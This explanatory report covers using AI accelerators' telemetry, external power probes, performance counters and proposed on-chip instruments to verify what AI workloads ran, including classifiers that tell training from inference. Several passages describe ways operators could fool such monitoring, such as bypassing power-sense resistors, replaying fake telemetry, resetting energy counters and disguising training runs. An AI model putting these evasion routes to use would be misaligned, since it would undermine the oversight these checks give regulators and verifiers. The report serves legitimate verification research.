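# Hardware-Based Transparency and Explainability for AI Systems

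## What would it mean for hardware to make an AI system transparent?

Transparency here means that someone outside an AI system can find out what it is, what it did and under what conditions. Hardware-based transparency is the attempt to learn this from the chips that run the system. Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that specialise in matrix arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A working accelerator draws current, moves data in and out of memory and counts some of its own operations. People can measure and log this activity, then sign the logs cryptographically.

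*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) sorted the ways of checking an AI developer's claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. It also asked standards bodies to draw up requirements for audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation, and cited the flight recorders in commercial aircraft as a precedent. Much of the hardware work since then has come from researchers who want to check whether developers follow rules on AI training, which is a different aim from explaining a system's individual decisions.

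### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a loan officer pastes a customer's file into a chat window and asks whether to grant the loan. The application, the top layer of the system, sends this text to a server. Software on the server splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The rules for splitting differ between models, according to Databricks' *LLM inference performance engineering best practices*.

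The tokens then enter the model, which consists mainly of weights. Training adjusts these numbers using data, and they stay fixed during inference, when the finished model runs on new inputs. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of Llama 2-13B, which has 13 billion weights in 40 successive blocks and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, and each block multiplies that list by matrices of weights and passes the result to the next block. These intermediate numbers are called activations. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a paper on reading weights directly, describes the static weights as holding what a network has learned to do and activations as its internal states during one pass.

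One pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or roughly 26 billion for this model. The pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special stop token. Generating a 200-token answer takes about 5 trillion operations, plus those needed to read the file.

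Reading a prompt and writing a response load the chip differently. While the accelerator reads, it handles hundreds or thousands of tokens together, and each weight it fetches from memory serves all of them, so its speed depends on how fast it can calculate. While it writes, it produces one token at a time for each user. For each token it must fetch all 26 gigabytes of weights again, plus a store of earlier results that grows by about 0.8 megabytes per token, so its speed depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* summarizes the difference in one ratio, the number of arithmetic operations per byte fetched from memory. For a single user with a long text, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates a minimum of about 5 milliseconds per token on eight TPU chips.

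A training step starts with the same forward pass as inference, then adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Training also needs far more memory than inference. The textbook's estimate for a 13-billion-weight model is 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 gigabytes for the optimiser's records and around 2.5 terabytes for activations, which inference can discard but training must keep for the backward pass.

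Several layers lie between the model and the chip, and the loan officer sees none of them. Software libraries turn an instruction such as "multiply these matrices" into small programs for the GPU. NVIDIA's platform for this is CUDA, AMD's is ROCm and Intel's is oneAPI (*GPU Hardware and Software Ecosystem*). The driver sits below the libraries, and NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* likens it to "the operating system of the GPU". Developers can ship their programs in an intermediate language, which the driver compiles for the particular chip when the program loads, so the instructions that the chip executes may not appear in the developer's files. Some GPUs also contain a small separate processor that takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes the firmware, or built-in control software, that runs it.

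The hardware also includes the chip itself, the power supply that feeds it and the network that joins it to other chips. Each TPU in the textbook's example has 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for 26 gigabytes of weights, so several chips must each hold part of the model and exchange activations over the network for every token. In fast inference, the delay on these links matters more than their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*.

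Several of these layers produce telemetry, measurements that a device takes of its own operation and reports elsewhere. An NVIDIA GPU, for instance, reports its power draw, temperature, clock speed and data traffic to the computer that hosts it. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses only such built-in readings.

### What happened, whether the report is true, and why

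Suppose the model advises against the loan, the bank refuses it, and six months later the customer complains. An investigator will first want to know what happened: which model and version of its weights received which text, when, and on whose machines. The bank has a log of all this, but the bank or its supplier wrote it, and either could have run a cheaper model than the one recorded. The investigator must therefore also find out whether the log is true. The customer will ask a third question: why the bank refused the loan.

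"Transparency" often covers all of these at once. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the subject differently. In its scheme, transparency answers "what happened" in a system, explainability answers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability answers "why", including what the decision means to the user. The scheme has no separate category for whether the report is true. That omission is reasonable in guidance for organisations that manage the risks of their own systems, but parties who distrust each other need to know whether a report is true before they can rely on any of these answers.

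Here, an explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output, in terms a person can use. This covers both NIST's "how" and its "why". Under guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, an explanation should likewise present the system's underlying logic as reasons that the affected person can easily understand. A complete record of the computation does not do this. A log of all 26 billion operations behind one token would record every multiplication, but the customer would learn nothing from it about her income or debts. The difference between what low-level measurements record and the meaning an observer wants to know is called the semantic gap.

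Explanations do, however, need accurate records of what ran. If an analyst derives an explanation from one model's weights but a different model produced the answer, the explanation does not explain that answer, however clear it is. According to the law firm Wiley's summary in *Can AI Explain Itself?*, NIST's draft principles for explainable AI require an explanation to correctly reflect the process that generated the output, and nobody can check this without knowing which process ran.

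### Why anyone looks to hardware

Logs work well when a company wants to debug its own product, but they are poor evidence against the company because the company writes them. Physical measurements are a second source of evidence. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) states that whatever a GPU executes "leaves a physical trace". The operator, meaning the party that runs the chips, can falsify its logs, but it cannot perform trillions of multiplications without drawing current.

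*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the standard situation, in which an operator declares what work a GPU is doing and a verifier, an outside party that does not trust the declaration, checks it. The verifier clamps its own probe around the GPU's supply cable and compares the current with what the declared work should draw. The operator controls all the software on the GPU but cannot touch the probe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes a larger scheme that also checks an operator's declarations. The operator labels each job as training or inference, and the verifier looks for large jobs that nobody declared.

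Readings that originate in a chip are not necessarily trustworthy. The GPU's own telemetry passes through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent the readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, noting that present GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust and that a capable adversary may have modified both the GPU and the computer around it. The verifier can instead bring its own instrument, but this requires physical access to the machine and provides only one signal, whereas telemetry provides many. Another option is attestation, in which the chip signs statements about itself and its software with a secret key in protected memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled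 Guarantees* (2025) notes that such signatures are difficult to fake but do not stop a developer from running other software without them.

There is also a practical argument based on scarcity. Anyone can copy data and algorithms around the world, whereas a chip is in one place and under one party's control. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on so few chips would barely affect the rest of computing. This is a good reason to watch the largest developers, who train on tens of thousands of accelerators or more. The argument is much weaker for the bank, which may need only a few.

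### Who wants to know what

The customer and the loan officer want reasons for a single answer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observes that a regulator may care more about how a model behaves over the whole range of inputs. The Responsible AI Initiative at BAIR, Berkeley's AI research laboratory, compares this to a building, where occupants need signs and exits, operators need blueprints, and inspectors need compliance reports.

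Operators use telemetry for maintenance, to check whether their chips are healthy and busy. Cloud providers rent chips to customers whose programs they did not write, and want to know whether any customer is secretly mining cryptocurrency. Chip makers have a commercial interest in where their products end up. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs and wired them together for AI training, against the company's terms of service. Governments want to know where export-controlled chips are and how much computation goes into a training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

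Most of these wishes are to know what happened and whether the report of it is true. The people who receive an AI system's answers are the main ones who want to know why it gave them, and they are the furthest from the hardware. Developers may want to prove that they follow the rules without revealing their weights or trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy as a requirement for any such mechanism, since a careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance.

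### Explainable hardware

"Explainable hardware" means chips that the people who depend on them can understand. This differs from using hardware to explain AI, which treats the chip as a source of evidence about the model. Speith, Speith and colleagues introduced the term in *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) and presented the work at the IEEE's requirements engineering conference in 2024.

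They trace the opacity of chips to three causes. The first is complexity. Apple's M1 Ultra has 114 billion transistors, and only a few specialised companies and agencies can physically inspect such a chip. The second is design software, which turns an engineer's description into a circuit using rules of thumb that, for complex circuits, give a different result on every run. The third is that manufacturers deliberately obscure their designs to protect them from copying.

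Speith and colleagues argue that nobody can truly explain a system while its hardware stays opaque, and that explaining the AI or its software alone is "insufficient". They base this on two definitions from earlier work. Under the first, a system is explainable to a person in a given context, with respect to some aspect of the system, if someone can give that person information that enables them to understand that aspect. Hardware is one aspect of the system, so a system with opaque hardware cannot be fully explained. Under the second, a system is trustworthy to someone if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. A system with faulty chips does not work properly, and a justified belief that the chips are sound requires information about them.

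The first definition supports less than they draw from it. It makes explainability relative to an aspect, so a person can understand why the model advised against the loan without understanding transistors. Any chip that does its arithmetic correctly will compute the same probabilities from the same weights and the same file, apart from small rounding differences, so the reasons for the advice lie in the model and the file. An explanation of *every* aspect must include the hardware, but few people need one, and it would have to include the driver too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, found that part of the CUDA driver is closed source, which made critical steps, such as starting a program on the GPU, hard to observe.

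The argument from trustworthiness is stronger, because chips do fail and people can tamper with them. Speith and colleagues cite research on malicious changes to machine-learning accelerators. If such a change switched a system's output from yes to no, an explanation based on the weights would describe a computation that never took place. But a person can have good grounds to believe that a chip works without understanding it, from tests or a long record of correct operation. The five approaches that Speith and colleagues list partly support this point. Trusted manufacturing, certification and testing mostly give assurance that a chip is sound, while only open designs and physical analysis let people, mostly experts, look inside.

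Their survey does not strengthen the case that these approaches help ordinary users. They asked 18 hardware experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how applicable each approach is to each group. The experts rated no approach as even moderately applicable to end users, and the highest-rated, standards and certifications, averaged 2.6. They recruited the experts through their professional networks and contacts, and they treat the end-user ratings with caution because the experts were guessing at laypeople's needs.

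Opaque hardware makes it somewhat harder to explain an answer and much harder to prove that a record is true. The problem is greatest for a verifier who relies on the chip's own readings. A performance counter, for example, is a register on the chip that counts events such as memory reads. If no outsider can inspect how the chip produces that count, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. A probe on the power cable removes most of that dependence, but it measures only current.

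## What can be measured on or around an AI chip?

Signals collected from a working accelerator differ in how much detail they preserve about the computation. A power reading reduces billions of operations to one number, while the traffic between a chip and its memory contains the weights and activations themselves. More detailed signals are generally harder to collect or available to fewer people.

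### Built-in readings

Programs on the host computer can query an NVIDIA GPU through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which comes with the driver. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari polled nine values once a second: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between the GPU and its host. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides these values, and polling them did not measurably slow the work. According to *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026), NVML can also return the total energy a GPU has used since the driver last loaded. An operator can therefore reset the total by reloading the driver.

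Users of the machine can read the power figure without administrator rights, but it is less precise than it looks. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, profiled more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared their readings with those of an external meter. On the A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre GPUs, the built-in sensor samples power during only a quarter of the running time, so the reading misses whatever the chip draws the rest of the time. Readings from NVIDIA's command-line tool for the same short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of up to 5 per cent, or about 30 watts on the largest GPUs.

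The readings also update slowly. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA GPUs produce a new power value about ten times a second. If a model writes a token every 5 milliseconds, each value covers about 20 tokens for every user on that GPU, and an observer who polls once a second gets one value for every 200 tokens.

On most recent GPUs, the sensor passes the supply current through small resistors and measures the voltage across them. Yang and colleagues mention that overclockers, hobbyists who run chips beyond their rated limits, short-circuit these resistors to get around the card's power limit. The card then registers less current than it draws. An operator could falsify the power reading in the same way, without changing any software.

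### Probes on the power supply

An external probe measures current without relying on the GPU's own sensor. One type clamps around the cable and measures the magnetic field that the current produces. Another sits in the supply line and uses a resistor, as the built-in sensor does. The clamp leaves the wiring intact but is usually less accurate.

Graphics cards that plug into a PCIe slot draw up to 75 watts through the slot itself, which a probe on the power cable misses. PowerSensor3, an open power meter design by van der Vlugt and colleagues, measures both supplies by using an adapter between the card and the slot. Its parts cost less than €100, and its cable module has a worst-case error of 5 watts. The meter takes 20,000 samples a second, or about 100 in the time a model generates one token, which is enough to follow the rise and fall of power within a single step. However, a GPU with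 a 1.4 GHz clock completes 70,000 cycles between two samples.

Access is the larger obstacle, since someone has to install the meter inside the server, close to the card. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the rack can, like a power meter, take readings without relying on the operator's chips or software. They argue that to trust the chip's own counters and clocks, a verifier would need tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

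### Counters and the sequence of programs

A power probe gives one total for the whole card, however fast it samples. Performance counters show which parts of the chip were busy. *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2018) reports that on ordinary processors, a user with administrator rights could choose from more than 1,000 kinds of event, such as failed lookups in the processor's fast local memory, but most systems had enough registers to count only six to eight at once.

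GPUs have a similar constraint. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring tool for clusters, continuously reports how active the compute and matrix units are, how busy the memory is, and how much data crosses PCIe and NVLink, the company's link between GPUs. On the A100's generation and older ones, some of these measurements need the same circuitry, so an operator may be unable to measure matrix unit use and whole-engine activity at the same time, according to NVIDIA. DCGM has low overhead because it collects only averages over an interval. NVIDIA warns that these averages do not show which GPU program or instruction produced them.

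A tracing tool can produce a finer record by logging the name, start time and duration of each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. The blocks of a language model are alike, so each block runs a similar sequence of kernels, and an observer can count the blocks from a trace of one pass. The trace contains very little information about the text. In a model that sends every token through the same weights, two loan files of equal length launch the same kernels even if the applicants' incomes differ.

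NVIDIA offers one tool for tracing the order of events, Nsight Systems, and another for examining individual kernels, Nsight Compute. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Why does NCU perform global serialized execution for all current kernels* recommends Nsight Systems when the original order of events must be preserved. Nsight Compute runs checks before each kernel launch, which take time and change the order in which work reaches the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, Nsight Compute inserts its own libraries into the application, intercepts the application's communication with the driver and collects counter values whenever a kernel starts. Only someone who controls the machine's software can do this, which in practice means the operator or the customer whose program it is.

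Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of the Nsight Compute profiler at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. They were arguing for their own signals, which have lower overhead, and the figure refers to one use of the profiler, in sept-usc's *Wave*. This research code, published on GitHub, checks claims about a model's size, partly by comparing the number of bytes each kernel loads with the theoretical number. The repository includes timings with and without the profiler on the H100 and two gaming GPUs, both for a single metric and for the full set, so others can check the overhead. Even at the lower figure, an operator could profile a short test but could not leave the profiler running on a live service.

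### Memory traffic and links between chips

None of these signals includes the numbers that the model computes with. Those numbers move between the processor and its memory, and between chips when a model is too large for one. DCGM measures the volume of this traffic with little overhead, but recording its contents is much harder. On data-centre GPUs, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so an outsider has few exposed wires to tap. There is also a lot of data to record. The 13-billion-weight model described earlier fetches 26 gigabytes of weights for each token it generates for a single user. At 5 milliseconds per token, a complete record of its memory traffic would grow by more than 5 terabytes a second.

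The operator has easier ways to see the contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out that prompts, answers and weights are normally unencrypted in the host computer's memory and on the links between devices. The host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) and a person with physical access can all read them there, as can another customer on the same machine who has enough privileges. Confidential computing hardware prevents this by encrypting data in the processor, on the links and in GPU memory, so that the operator can run a model without being able to read it.

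This protection also hides some of the coarser signals from an observer. McDougall, Wadle and colleagues (2025), in *IPU*, note that the secure mode of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, disables monitoring. A verifier who wants both the privacy of a confidential mode and the evidence from performance counters may find that the two conflict.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would cover what enters and leaves the cluster, but not what happens inside it.

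### How large a full record would be

Keeping a model's internal states would require storing a lot of data. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 values of 2 bytes for every token, the layer outputs for one token take up 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. A service that processes 10,000 tokens a second would produce about 13 gigabytes of layer outputs every second. The total would be larger, because each layer also computes intermediate values that its output does not include.

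The table compares this with smaller records, assuming 4 bytes for each built-in reading and each token. The figures for the readings and the power probe are for one GPU.

| Record | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built-in readings, once a second | 36 bytes | 3.1 MB |
| Power probe with four modules, 20,000 samples a second | 320 kB | 28 GB |
| The text, stored as token numbers | 40 kB | 3.5 GB |
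| Outputs of one layer | 164 MB | 14 TB |
| Outputs of all 80 layers | 13 GB | 1.1 PB |

A full day of built-in readings takes up about as much space as the layer outputs for two or three tokens. The readings are about 1,000 times smaller than the text of the conversations, so nobody could reconstruct the conversations from them. Nearly all information about the content is lost before the data leaves the chip, though the readings can still reveal isolated facts about the work.

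Full capture preserves the content but requires a lot of storage and bandwidth. The layer outputs would fill more than fifty 20-terabyte drives a day. McDougall and colleagues give the capacity of an A100's PCIe link as 32 gigabytes a second. Sending all the outputs through one such link would use about 40 per cent of its capacity and compete with the service's normal traffic.

Much of this record would be redundant, because an investigator who has the weights and the tokens can rerun the model and recompute the layer outputs, apart from small rounding differences. Storing the text takes only 3.5 gigabytes a day. For the refused loan, it is sensible to keep the customer's file, the answer and the exact version of the model. A direct recording is worth making mainly when someone doubts that the chip ran this model on this text, or suspects that it calculated wrongly.

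### Keeping only part of the data

Sampling is the simplest way to shrink a recording. Keeping the layer outputs for one answer in 1,000 cuts the rate to 13 megabytes a second, or about 1.1 terabytes a day. That would suit a regulator who wants to know how a model typically behaves, but the loan customer's answer would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being missing. Recording one of the 80 layers for every answer would include hers, but an analyst would have to know in advance which layer matters.

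A trigger runs the recorder only when a condition holds, such as when the application marks a request as a credit decision. This can capture every case of a known kind in full. But someone must choose the condition beforehand, so the trigger may miss faults that nobody foresaw.

A summary covers everything but in less detail, because the chip calculates a statistic as it runs and discards the underlying values. Engineers had already built instruments that do this for machine-learning circuits on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA has too few pins to send out its internal signals at full speed, so debugging tools store them in a trace buffer, a small memory on the chip that the engineer reads after the run.

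To make better use of this memory, Noronha, Zhao and colleagues built instruments that monitor an array of weights or activations and store only a summary for each input (*On-chip FPGA Debug Instrumentation for Machine Learning Applications*, 2019). They reasoned that a single weight has no "correct" value during training because the combined effect of all the weights matters, so an engineer may learn more from the distribution of values than from a few exact ones.

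In their largest test, an image-processing circuit produced 25,088 values of 32 bits for each image, and the trace buffer held 100 kilobits. The next table shows how many images fit in the buffer. The overheads are calculated from their measurements, relative to the same circuit without instruments. "Logic" means the FPGA's basic circuit elements.

| Instrument | What it stores | Images held | Extra logic | Clock speed lost |
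|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every value | 0.12 | 37% | 0.1% |
| Histogram, 32 ranges | How many values fall in each range | 195 | 15% | 6% |
| Histogram, 128 ranges | The same, in finer ranges | 48 | 48% | 11% |
| Map of zeros | Whether each value is close to zero | 3 | 3% | 6% |
| Count of zeros | How many values are zero | 6,666 | 3% | 0.4% |

The raw trace could not hold even one image, while the count of zeros covered thousands of images but did not show where the zeros were. The instruments slowed small circuits more, and on the smallest one the map of zeros lowered the maximum clock speed by 24 per cent. Noronha and colleagues designed the instruments to find faults, such as activations stuck at their maximum value. A histogram does this well, but it would not show which part of an image led the model to its answer.

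### Instruments designed into future chips

An engineer can add an instrument to an FPGA for one test and remove it afterwards, but a GPU's circuits are fixed at manufacture, so its designers have to plan for measurement in advance. McDougall and colleagues propose building a small programmable processor, the introspection processing unit (IPU), beside each part of the chip that designers want to observe. Designers connect up to 32 signals to each IPU before manufacture, and the program that analyses them can be changed at any time afterwards. The IPU reads these signals but cannot alter the circuit it observes.

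This design makes all three compromises. A trigger starts and stops the analysis when the observed program reaches chosen addresses. Built-in instructions produce histograms, so the unit exports a few bytes instead of the raw signals. Sampling is partly involuntary, because the IPU drops any data that arrives while it is processing the previous input. A buffer would only postpone the loss whenever data arrives faster than the unit can process it, and the unit must not slow the main chip. McDougall and colleagues simulated the effect on an ordinary processor, where the unit attributed delays to individual instructions. The dropped data typically caused errors below 3 per cent, but up to 12 per cent for a couple of programs.

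McDougall and colleagues' GPU example attaches an IPU to each of 108 compute units. Each IPU counts the clock cycles in which the ordinary arithmetic circuits, the matrix circuits and the memory system are active, and sends out three bytes every 256 cycles. It would take up about 0.6 per cent of its compute unit's area and draw 4.7 milliwatts, around half a per cent of the unit's power. For the whole GPU, they estimate an output of 1.7 gigabytes a second, which longer counting windows would reduce. This is a lot of data for a record that shows only which circuits were busy, not the values they computed. The figures come from simulations and a circuit-level design, not a manufactured chip. They also acknowledge that the extra traffic on the PCIe link could interfere with other work.

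One proposed measurement that comes closer to the model's content is a histogram of the values that the matrix circuits produce, with 1,024 ranges and one report every million cycles. At 4 bytes per range and a 1.4 GHz clock, 108 compute units each reporting a histogram would send out about 620 megabytes a second in total. Servers usually process tokens for many users together, so the histogram would mix the loan officer's request with other people's. It might show that something unusual had happened on the chip, but it could hardly show in whose conversation.

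The chip's designer decides who can use an IPU. The unit runs only cryptographically signed programs, and the designer can reject all outside programs, accept them after reviewing their source code, or accept those from approved developers. McDougall and colleagues intend the unit for chip makers and their partners, and say it would be disabled in untrusted deployments, as other diagnostic tools often are. The current proposal therefore does little for a verifier who distrusts the operator.

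Checking the data on the chip would avoid most of the exports. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes a unit for GPUs, ShadowScope+, that gathers counter samples from the compute units and compares them with a stored reference from a known good run. The comparison takes little circuitry, mainly a few adders, subtractors and comparators, and a buffer that holds 144 bytes of the reference at a time. Most of the slowdown comes from moving the samples across the GPU's internal network, which the running program also uses, and from loading the reference from memory.

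## Can hardware show what kind of work a chip is doing?

A few coarse measurements are usually enough to tell training from inference, even though both use the same chips, the same matrix arithmetic and often the same model. In two 2026 studies, one using a GPU's built-in readings and the other a probe on its power cable, about 97 or 98 per cent of recordings were classified correctly. The task is harder in a working data centre because, if few of the chips are training, even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

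### How training differs from inference

The backward pass, which only training needs, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. This raises the total for the 13-billion-weight model described earlier from 26 billion to about 78 billion operations per token. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that a developer can avoid the extra energy use only by giving up the weight updates.

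However, an outside observer does not know how many tokens the chip has processed. A GPU running inference can draw about as much power as one that is training, while processing more tokens in the same time. The pattern of activity over time is more useful than the total.

Each training step ends with the optimiser update. The update performs only a few simple operations on each weight, but the chip has to fetch the weight, its calculated correction and the optimiser's records from memory, then write the results back. The arithmetic circuits spend most of this time waiting for data, so the chip draws less power. In recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp, the update appears as a brief, deep dip between stretches of heavier computation. They found that the update did more than anything else to make training recognisable.

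For the three models with reported cycle lengths, a full cycle took between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds. A monitor that polls once a second cannot follow a dip lasting a small fraction of a second. It can pick up slower differences, such as how quickly a job fills the memory after it starts. Training also tends to repeat the same step for hours, while the load on an inference service rises and falls with its users' requests.

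A measurement taken at a single moment is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic could identify training by itself. They ran 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100, deliberately choosing difficult cases, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. Language models processing a prompt had almost exactly the same ratio as training, which makes sense because processing a prompt is the same computation as the forward pass of a training step. Models generating an answer were easier to distinguish from training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

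### Classifying built-in readings

For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in signals once a second during 1,404 runs. They used nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192 gigabytes. In 867 of the runs, they trained models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and they disguised the work in 421 of these training runs. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

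They cut the recordings into short overlapping windows and calculated 166 statistics for each one, including the average power, the spread of memory use, and how well the power at one moment predicts the power a few seconds later. A random forest then classified each window by combining the answers of 400 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples. The researchers also tried logistic regression, which only adds up weighted statistics. Its accuracy was 89.8 per cent, about 8 points lower than the forest's, so combinations of readings evidently carry information that individual readings do not.

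The version of the classifier intended for use works in two steps. It first uses every statistic to identify whether the work is AI. If it is, the classifier then distinguishes training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Leaving those out keeps it from merely learning what is normal for a particular GPU.

With 30-second windows, the forest was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training (its recall) and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the other work as training (its false-positive rate). Training made up more than half of the data, so a program that always answered "training" would have been right more than half of the time.

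Different runs of the same program could end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the test easier. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also tested the classifier on each program in turn after withholding it from training, using only undisguised work. Average accuracy was 97.6 per cent, which suggests the classifier had learned something more general than how particular programs behave.

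The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When tested on a GPU model left out of its training data, it made no errors for eight of the nine models. On the ninth, the B200, it scored 99.4 per cent according to the paper's text and 99.8 per cent according to its table. It had been trained on many of the same programs running on other GPUs, so this result does not show how it would handle new software. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Classifiers trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs, while those trained on one data-centre model scored above 90 per cent on the others. A regulator would therefore need training data from several kinds of chip. The study did not cover Google's TPUs or AMD's and Huawei's accelerators, and nobody has shown that the method works on them.

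The GPU's built-in power sensor has known flaws, so Rahman and Tajdari compared it with a smart plug on one desktop computer during 49 runs. For ordinary work, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. Readings for individual seconds were less reliable, typically deviating by 38 watts. The sensor seems good enough for averages over many seconds, at least on that consumer card. The comparison did not include the A100 or H100, whose sensors measure power for only a quarter of the running time.

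More seriously, the study did not test inference for many users at once, which is how commercial chatbots run. Its largest machines had eight GPUs, whereas the largest developers train on tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to be distinctive because of the communication it requires. They write that their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic between GPUs during multi-GPU training, but none of the nine signals measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up indirect effects.

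### Classifying the current in the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, a data-centre GPU, and took 10 million samples a second. Each of their 930 recordings lasts five seconds and contains about 50 million samples of one signal. Polling nine readings once a second gives 45 numbers over the same period.

The experiments covered 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights, each recorded during inference and three ordinary kinds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Twenty-five other workloads, such as sorting numbers and copying memory, represented non-AI computation. Most of these repeated a single operation in a loop, so they give little idea of how the detector would handle a complete program such as a climate simulation.

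The detector is again a two-step random forest, using 30 statistics, mostly the share of the signal in different frequency bands. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on models it had not learned from, and it sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.8 per cent for always answering "training".

The probe measures only fluctuations in the current at 34 cycles a second or faster, so the detector had no information about average power. It succeeded using only the rhythm of the work, without the threefold difference in energy that Rahman and Tajdari emphasise.

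It did not need such fast sampling either. Nearly all of the signal from AI work lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still 94.6 per cent. The €100 power meter described earlier samples at about half that rate, so a suitable instrument need not be expensive.

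Two design choices limit how far the result extends. The inference recordings cover only the reading of text, and they use the same batch sizes as training. The recordings of a given model therefore differ only in the task, and the comparison uses the part of inference that most resembles training. But a live service also writes answers. Writing depends on memory speed, as the optimiser update does, and might produce quiet periods that a detector could mistake for updates.

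The researchers also chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. A large run may take more than five seconds per step, so a single recording could miss the update entirely. Longer recordings would solve this. The effect of using only one physical GPU is harder to assess, because the study has no evidence on whether a detector built for one H200 works on another H200, let alone on a different GPU model. Rahman and Tajdari's results across nine GPU models are encouraging, but they come from different signals.

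### Estimating the size of a model

Performance counters allow finer distinctions than power measurements. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave*, a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy from 24 counters that a profiler collects for each GPU program. They warn that this figure is not comparable with their own, because *Wave* separates families of inference while they separate training from everything else.

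However, the code sept-usc published for *Wave* checks claims about a model's size. Rahman and Tajdari also cite the paper under a different title from the one in the repository. The figure of 87 to 93 per cent is therefore second-hand and uncertain.

The size check relies on larger models multiplying larger matrices or having more layers, which changes the number of operations the GPU performs and the number of bytes it loads. Suppose a provider claims that its model has at least 6 billion weights. The software searches for a smaller model that would have produced the same counter values. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests in the repository use models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families, with claims 25 per cent below and 25 per cent above the true size. For a model with 8 billion weights, a claimed minimum of 6 billion should pass and a claimed minimum of 10 billion should fail.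 A similar check covers claims about a model's maximum size.

This would help the investigator of the refused loan find out whether the bank's supplier secretly ran a cheaper model. The check should detect a much smaller substitute, but it should miss one of the same shape, such as an outdated version of the model or a copy retrained to refuse more loans. This is because the counters reflect the dimensions of the model's matrices and hardly at all the numbers in them.

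### Work that someone has disguised

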